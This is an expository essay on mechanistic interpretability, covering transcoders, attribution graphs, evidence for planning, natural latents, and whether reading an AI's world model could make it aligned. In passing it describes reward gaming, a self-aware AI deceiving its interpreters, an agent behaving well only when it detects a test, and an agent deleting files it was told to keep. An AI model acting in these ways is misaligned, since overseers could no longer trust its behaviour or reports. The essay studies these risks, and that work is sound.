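A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites the activations $h$ at one place in the model as a combination of a few of them:

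$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula computes how active each feature is, and the function $f$ sets most values in $z$ to zero. The second formula adds up the directions of the active features. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. To label a feature, people read the texts on which it is most active and check which output tokens it makes more likely.

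A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but not how the model computes the activations at the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a sparse autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its influence through an MLP layer is hard to trace. A *transcoder* uses the same two formulas but predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each feature performs a small, visible part of the layer's computation.

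In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained one with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. On average, 235 features were active at each token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

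### Building the graph

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than average because they picked prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% probability. Even so, a substitute that differs from the original this often cannot explain a particular output.

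Researchers therefore correct the replacement for one prompt at a time. They run the original model, record what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token, and add the difference back as a fixed error term:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + e(x).$$

They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. The resulting *local replacement model* has exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the match is exact because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss. It would be exact even with a useless transcoder, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

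The freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, who extended the method to a model that also reads images, write the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, and $e_t$ is the pattern that activates the target. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from source to target. Apart from constant bias terms, the edges into a feature add up to its input before $f$ is applied. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.25, and an error term that adds 0.5. Its total input is $1.5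 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5$, and "Dallas" contributes 60% of it.

This is the activation multiplied by a gradient, as in attribution patching, where the gradient only approximates the effect of a large change. Here the gradient gives the exact effect, but only for the frozen model.

The full graph links the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs, and it can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale those entering each node to add up to 1, and follow the credit back from the output along every path, much as Walker and Ewetz did with tokens. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node is

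$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Their usual settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. A person then groups features that play similar roles into *supernodes*. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts can form one supernode if all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D.

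The steps so far describe only the replacement model. In the last step, researchers change the features' contributions inside the original model and check whether its other activations and its output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that part of this test is almost certain to succeed. With attention frozen, suppressing feature A will lower feature B roughly as the edge between them predicts, because both calculations use the same weights. The informative results are the effects further along the chain and on the output.

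### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Token-level attribution can credit "Dallas" and "capital" for this answer, but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt. It therefore cannot show whether the model worked out the state or had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

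In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital, and both groups lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside this two-step path, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and memory.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

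In the most telling experiment, the researchers identified features for California using a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the graph primarily explains the substitute model, but that the swap's effect comes from the original model. If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, the swap would probably not have produced the predicted answer.

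One successful swap could be a lucky choice. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, which makes larger tests possible. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) repeated the Dallas study on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their software sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes. They then tried to swap every pair of US states. The swaps produced the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 cases, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for features chosen only for their influence in the graph.

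These figures strongly support the labels, but they support the two-step account less. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo searched for the best strength and the best combination of three groups of features, which stood for the city, the state and the capital. They ran the same kinds of search for the controls, so the comparison is fair. However, swapping the capital features can change the answer without involving the state. Success rates on other questions varied widely, with 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

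### Planning a word in advance

Features can also represent something the model has not yet written. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Replacing them with a feature for "green" affected the final word only if the researchers made the change at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

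In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word meets two conditions, so finding the word in the activations is not enough. The representation must cause the model to output that word later (*forward planning*) and to write a context that suits the word (*backward planning*). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and may need that representation to answer. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so only the first condition is met.

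Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences in which one word depends on the next. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. All the models usually got "a" right. The two smallest never chose "an", and only the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that led to features promoting "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed. Boosting random features didn't help. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, the effects shrank, so the "accountant" features work largely through the "an" features rather than by promoting "an" directly.

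One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen respond with sentences about animals leaving, in which the model must subtract to find how many remain and write "there is" before "1 dog". A verb and a number are much less likely to be treated as a unit, and the larger models had planning features here too. Some smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they could do the subtraction.

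Couplets gave weaker results. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another poem, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word of each line and had the model fill it in while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model found the new rhyme about equally often whether the rest of the line came from the steered run or the original one, so the words leading up to the rhyme had not prepared for it. The models seem to write most of the line freely and then, near the end, look back for the rhyme.

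*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for planning at the line break in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. Injecting rhyme features had an effect almost exclusively at the last token before the rhyming word. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, so this search could have missed a plan stored in other features. Another experiment avoids that problem because it uses no transcoder. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

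Jacopin treats this as a limit on the Claude result rather than a refutation, and it fits the trend across the Qwen models. Few open transcoders exist for large models, so it is hard for researchers outside the companies to check how far the trend continues.

### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Error terms cause some of the failures. In one example, the model refused a deliberately misspelled request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words were error terms, which have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal.

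Frozen attention hides other computations. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph likewise showed that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the list, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Attention depends on a match between two positions, so the method has to attribute it to pairs of features, and the number of pairs grows quickly.

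A standard graph also shows only active features, but an output may depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues discovered this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. A graph for Jordan alone would not have included the suppressed features unless someone had thought to add them.

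Even where people can read the graph, their interpretation depends on how its features are labeled. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" is too broad for any one feature. In Birardi and Paulo's Dallas graph, one feature was active on the word "is" and looked like a detector for it. On other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and these positions all came right before "capital". Checking a feature on varied prompts before naming it can catch mistakes like this.

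### Does the transcoder compute what the model computes?

A transcoder can reproduce every layer's output through different steps from the ones the model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network whose true circuit is known, where the transcoder replaced multi-step chains with sums of single steps. In the Dallas example, an early feature could write "Dallas" to one layer, "Texas" to a later layer and "Austin" to a layer after that. All the outputs would be right, but the graph would show Dallas leading directly to Austin. Training can favour this because it rewards having fewer active features. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

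This kind of error hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so it doesn't undermine the finding that Claude used a Texas step. But the shortcut could be partly a product of the transcoder.

Experiments on the original model suggest that the graph is only partly faithful to it. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the influence that the graph assigned. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The predictions are therefore least reliable for chains that span many layers.

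The most recent evaluation, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), casts doubt on the features themselves. It examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. In late layers of several models, these copies accounted for more than half of feature activity. To see which features compute what the model computes, the researchers compared how a small change in input changes the output of the MLP and of the transcoder. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and about the same for the neuron copies alone, but only about 0.05 for the other features.

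The other features also depended heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the second run. This instability is far more serious than a few disputed labels, because a graph built from the second transcoder could divide the same computation into different parts.

Still, transcoders can find things that neurons miss. For 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase, while almost no neuron was. The low similarity also applies only to small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions. The Texas swap could work even if no part of the model matched the Texas features exactly, as long as those features write a direction that later layers use as "Texas". The swap is therefore better evidence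 for that direction than for the edges that lead to it.

### From one graph to a world model

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, while a world model covers a range of possible situations. The Dallas graph doesn't show whether "Houston" would activate the same Texas features, or whether the model would use them to say which states border Texas. It also doesn't show how the model relates places whose features the prompt didn't activate, so the graph can't be compared with a map.

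Ameisen and colleagues tried to go beyond single prompts by studying the weights between features, which stay the same for every input. Most of these weights were hard to interpret, because features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The method worked better for sums of two numbers below 100, where the researchers could record each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, one group of features computed the last digit, 5, another computed a rough total of 92, and together they gave 95.

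Even this explanation only roughly predicts the effects of interventions. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model output 91.

A single feature is easier to generalise than a graph, because the transcoder can compute its activation on any input. If a graph for the walk RRRR traced the ban on R to a feature labelled "square 5", we could test the label by checking whether the feature is also active on RRLRRR, which ends on the same square.

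## Would reading an AI's world model make it safe?

Probes, swaps and attribution graphs each recover part of what a network represents. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the alignment researcher Ruthenis argues that recovering all of it, for an AI at least as capable as people in every field, would be enough for *alignment*, even if the AI's plans, habits and goals stayed unreadable. Alignment means getting an AI to reliably do what its developers intend.

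The argument has four premises. The first is that a capable system keeps its knowledge of the world in one place, apart from the machinery that makes decisions. The second is that this knowledge is made up of concepts people recognise. The third is that the system stores it in a consistent format, so anyone who deciphers the format can read all of it. The fourth is that someone who can read all of it has several ways to build a safe AI. We begin with the fourth premise because it explains why anyone would want the others to be true.

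### What the knowledge would be for

If the developers of the robot vacuum cleaner reward it for camera images of a clean floor, it can earn the reward by cleaning the living room or by pointing the camera at a clean corner. The developers want a clean room, but "the room is clean" is not an input feature. Ruthenis calls this general difficulty the *pointers problem*. People care about abstract things, while training most easily rewards what a sensor can measure. If the robot's world model recorded whether the room was clean, and the developers could find that record, they could base the reward on it.

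Ruthenis describes three ways to use such access. Developers could train the existing system further, with a reward defined by the concepts they had found. They could keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker to use it. Or they could write a procedure by hand that searches the world model for actions with good outcomes, although this would require a better understanding of how agents work.

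They would also have to choose a target. Ruthenis suspects that the obvious one, "human values", doesn't refer to anything definite because people's values are too incoherent. Better targets might be *corrigibility* (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) or the concept of doing what a speaker means. If none of these worked, people could still study the world model for new scientific knowledge without attaching a decision-maker to it.

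### The natural abstraction hypothesis

All of this depends on finding concepts such as "clean" in the system. The main reason to expect them there is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. The second is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn to use roughly the same ones.

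A gas in a sealed box is the standard example. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving, so after a short time their original positions and velocities are useless for prediction. Only a few quantities remain useful, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. These are the best basis for predicting the gas, whether the predictor is a person, an alien or a neural network.

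Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one observer's concept must translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each explains the connection between them by some hidden quantity. Alice's quantity $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

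The equation on the left, *mediation*, requires that once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation gives us any more information about the other. The one on the right, *redundancy*, requires that either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. Suppose we roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as the other. The bias then approximately meets both conditions, because each half gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, and once we know the bias, one half doesn't help us predict the other.

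If Alice's quantity is a natural latent, it is a function of any quantity Bob uses that satisfies mediation. This is because Bob's quantity must capture everything the two observations have in common, and that includes Alice's quantity, which can be worked out from either observation. The converse also holds, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden quantity, so Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of his only if it is a function of each observation.

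The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

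The walker's square is nearly a natural latent between the earlier and later parts of a long walk. The earlier moves determine the square exactly, and once we know the square, they don't help predict the later moves. Over a long enough run of later moves, the walker almost always touches both walls, which reveals the square where the run started. So any other quantity that accounts for the connection between the two parts must determine the square, at least approximately.

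But the complete list of earlier moves is also such a quantity, and we would have to count Rs and Ls to get the square from it. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg required the function in their definition of a world model to be simple, to exclude this case. The theorem also assumes that both observers make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to the network that only checks the last four moves.

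The conditions may still help someone examine a network. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests looking for directions in the activations that satisfy both conditions for two sets of die rolls. Those directions would carry approximately the same information as what Alice calls the bias, even if nobody had labelled any examples. But so far the theory offers little help with finding them. In *The Plan* (2025), a progress report, Wentworth writes that natural latents reveal much more about what information must be passed around than about how to represent it. He calls the question of how networks store the structure of their environment "wide open", and Ruthenis's hope of deciphering a whole world model at once depends on the answer.

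### Do networks learn the same concepts?

Wentworth presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from comparisons between networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text. One of their tests takes $n$ captioned images and finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image in a vision network's activations. It then measures how many of these are also neighbours in a language model's activations for the captions.

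Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Let $C$ be the matrix of covariances between two sets of standardised activations, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ activations per input. If the two sets are independent, the expected sum of the squared entries of $C$ is

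$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n - 1},$$

which grows as the networks get wider. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match tends to look better by chance. The overlap between neighbours is less vulnerable. Its expected value by chance is $k/(n-1)$, about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 images, whatever the width of the networks.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects by recomputing every score with the images and captions randomly paired. The neighbour overlap remained significant, but the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared. They conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

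*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction may have removed a real trend. Gröger and colleagues had corrected the best score over all pairs of layers, but how high that best score gets by chance depends on the networks' activations. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question.

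None of this would show that networks share our concepts. Two networks can both represent photographs of kitchens as similar while neither represents whether a kitchen is clean. The networks also learn from pictures people took and sentences people wrote, so the similarity between them may reflect those sources. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation. The results do make it more likely that an AI groups dogs and trees roughly as we do, but they are much weaker evidence about corrigibility.

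### One store of knowledge or many

Ruthenis's case for a single store of knowledge begins with planning. An AI might play chess against someone while arguing with them. The opponent's moves give clues to how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the game. An AI with separate models of chess and conversation would miss these connections. In general, nobody can predict which facts a plan will need, so a good planner needs access to all of them. If many parts of the system use the same knowledge, its format also has to stay stable enough for them all to read it.

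These are arguments about what would be useful, but the networks researchers have examined don't clearly work this way. Ruthenis discusses a language model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model described the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. Christensen and Smith's edit to Tiger Woods's sport also worked in only one direction. Even the taxi model, whose whole world was a street map, used separate mechanisms for its position and the direction of its destination.

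Ruthenis considers three explanations: language models may have a unified world model that researchers have failed to find, they may need to become more capable before they develop one, or there may be no pressure to develop one. Ruthenis favours a mixture of the first two. Both are possible, but the second is hard to test before we would have to rely on it.

Ruthenis also distinguishes a store of concepts from a *simulation engine*, which uses them to imagine what would happen, and admits that most of the arguments apply only to the store. This is a serious limitation because world models are "lazy", meaning they work out details only when needed. Someone who knows the rules of chess has not stored the outcome of every game. Likewise, someone who had read an AI's whole store of concepts might not know what the AI would later conclude from it.

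### Several concepts where we have one

People can be grouped by nationality, profession or political beliefs, and Ruthenis notes that each grouping leads to a different, useful hierarchy of concepts. Based on this, a commenter on the essay objects that an AI may have several internal concepts that roughly match one of ours, and that the way we train it affects which of them it learns. If so, searching a finished system for good goals would be too late, and we would have to influence how it learned its concepts.

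Ruthenis replies that this would mean the natural abstraction hypothesis, the essay's starting point, fails. Ruthenis concedes that "human values" may be too muddled to pick out, but argues that corrigibility or doing what people mean should be more definite. That seems too quick, because several natural concepts could fit the same tests. Our robot might represent whether the floor looks clean, whether it is free of dust and whether the owner is satisfied. Each could be a natural concept, and all three would agree in nearly every room the developers tested. They would stop agreeing once the robot had a reason to satisfy one without the others, for example by hiding the dust under a rug. Since even tiny XOR networks had thousands of incompatible explanations that passed the same tests, developers could easily pick the wrong concept.

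An AI's world model may also lack some concepts altogether. A comment on *The Plan* argues that love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so these concepts may be natural for us but not for an AI. Ruthenis responds to such worries by arguing that a concept can be complicated and still be necessary. An advanced AI would need to understand human psychology well to predict what people do, just as it would need detailed knowledge of chemistry to design new materials. This is a good reason to expect the AI to have concepts of what people want and approve of, but it's less clear that prediction requires a concept of what would be good for them.

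Another commenter is more optimistic, because even very small language models have a signal for whether a writer is happy about something. The sentiment neuron is one example, and such signals are easy to find. But as we saw, adding the word "Wonderful" to short film reviews misled a classifier that read the same network's final activations. An AI rewarded for raising a signal like that could learn to add the word. A readout that describes ordinary text well enough may be a very bad target for a system trying to maximise it.

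### From knowledge to goals

Two systems can have the same concepts but different goals. When a commenter raised this, Ruthenis replied that the argument does not involve inferring an AI's goals from its knowledge. An AI can know what a paperclip is without wanting paperclips. The plan is to find a concept in the world model and then train or build an AI that values it.

This answers the objection, but safety then depends heavily on the training. If developers retrain the existing system, its old goals may survive, and by assumption nobody can read them to check. A new decision-maker would have no old goals, which Ruthenis considers the advantage of building one. One commenter also prefers this approach and calls retraining the existing system "much more hopeless". However, training could give the new decision-maker unintended goals too, and Ruthenis expects learned habits to be far harder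 to read than a world model. A hand-written search procedure would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to write one that could handle a world model this large.

Any powerful decision-maker could also exploit mistakes in the world model it optimises against, even if the model is mostly accurate. Suppose a program searched one of the distorted street maps drawn from a taxi model's routes for the shortest way across Manhattan. It would favour any invented street that offered a shortcut. 99% of the map's streets might be real, but the search would tend to find the other 1%.

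Reading an AI's world model would be especially informative if the AI had an accurate model of itself, since the world model would then include a description of the AI's own goals. Ruthenis warns against relying on this, because an AI that understood itself so well might also be able to deceive the people reading it. There should be a stage when an AI understands itself well enough to be informative and cannot yet deceive its readers, but an AI that was improving quickly could pass through it before anyone noticed.

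### Building a readable model instead

By September 2025, Ruthenis had turned to a different plan. *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a powerful world model without an agent, in a language that people can already read. People would use the model to solve problems whose solutions might get them out of danger, such as how to interpret neural networks fully or enhance human intelligence. They would not use it to point an AI at human goals.

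The method is compression, in which a program would look for the shortest description of a large body of data, with length measured in a language such as Python. For the walker, a few lines that add 1 for R, subtract 1 for L and forbid leaving the row are much shorter than a list of legal walks. They are also much shorter than a neural network, because each of its parameters would count towards the length. Ruthenis expects the shortest description of the real world to consist of many small steps, each simple once we understand the ones before it.

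Finding that description involves three problems. The first is to learn an abstraction from examples of its parts, such as a cell from its molecules. The second is to recognise the same abstraction in a new place, as when a moving pattern in the Game of Life passes from one group of squares to the next. The third is to divide raw data into sets that show the same structure repeatedly. These problems depend on each other, since a program can't learn an abstraction without examples or easily recognise examples without knowing the abstraction. Ruthenis described the theory of the first problem as well developed, but had not yet formalised the second and had only preliminary ideas about the third. Ruthenis calls an estimate of three to five years for the whole project optimistic, and with two of the three problems not yet formalised, it looks very optimistic.

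Readers of the agenda raised several objections:

- A good world model may require an agent. There is no end of facts to discover about the wrinkles in a shirt, and something has to decide which are worth knowing. Ruthenis replies that people can choose the training data and then combine the model's concepts themselves.
- Powerful predictors have to be complicated, according to a theorem by Shane Legg. Ruthenis answers that a complicated thing can still be easy to navigate. Nobody can hold Wikipedia in mind, but anyone can look something up in it.
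- A model of the world must include the agents in it, and a simulated agent might try to influence the people running the simulation. Ruthenis takes this danger seriously and suggests using only data about subjects such as physics or biology.

The drawback of the last reply is that a model without people would also lack the concepts sought in the earlier essay, such as what a person means by an instruction. Such a model could help design a drug, but it couldn't be used to judge whether an assistant had understood its user.

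A more modest idea is to let an unreadable AI propose actions, and then to check those actions against an explicit model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm. For the walker, the verifier would apply the rules of the row to each proposed move and reject an R on square 5, whether the network tracked the square or only checked the last four moves.

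This removes the need to find our concepts inside a trained network, but people have to write them down instead. The guarantee holds only as far as the explicit model is right. If someone removed square 5 from the row but not from the model, the verifier would approve a move that took the walker off the end. Checking is therefore most promising where people already have good models, as they do for many machines. Specifying everything a conversation might do to a person is much harder.

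### Using input attribution for the same purpose

Suppose an AI agent deletes files it was told to keep. Input attribution might trace the deletion mainly to a sentence on a web page the agent had read. The developer could then run the agent again without that sentence and check whether it still deleted the files. This would contribute to safety without requiring a theory of the agent's concepts. Attribution could also show that an agent behaved well mainly because of a phrase indicating that it was being tested.

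Input attribution can't solve the pointers problem, because it credits the same measurements that Ruthenis wants to get beyond. Developers can't learn how to reward a clean room from the pixels that made the robot predict a reward. Attribution also needs an output to explain, which is a problem if the worst behaviour occurs only in situations that nobody has tried. If researchers could read and test a world model, it might at least help them choose which situations to try next.

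Attribution and reading a world model work better together. Once researchers have found a concept in the activations, they can attribute a decision to it, as they attributed Othello moves to squares on the internal board. For the agent that deleted files, it may be useful to test whether the decision depended on its representation of what the user wanted, though the result would apply only to the cases they examined.

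### How much assurance researchers expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei set an ambitious goal for interpretability. He wanted it to work like a medical scan, with a high probability of finding problems such as deception or a desire for power. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

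Amodei wants to look inside models because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He cites an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The experiment shows that the tools can help with an investigation, but not how often they would find a flaw that nobody had planted, or how confident we should be when they find nothing.

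Amodei also thinks that even a small model may have a billion concepts or more. If so, the more than 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet were at most about 3% of its concepts. Newer methods may not need such a catalogue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate explanations of activations in ordinary language. These are much easier to read than the activations themselves, but a fluent explanation can be wrong, so researchers would still have to check it by changing the activations.

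Other researchers doubt that controlling models through their internals is useful yet. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger, whose work on causal abstraction was discussed earlier, says that the field first needs to find a setting where steering a model through its activations is a good idea, and that he has not seen one. Ruthenis's plan would require considerably more than steering, because the concepts would have to stay accurate while a powerful system optimised for them.
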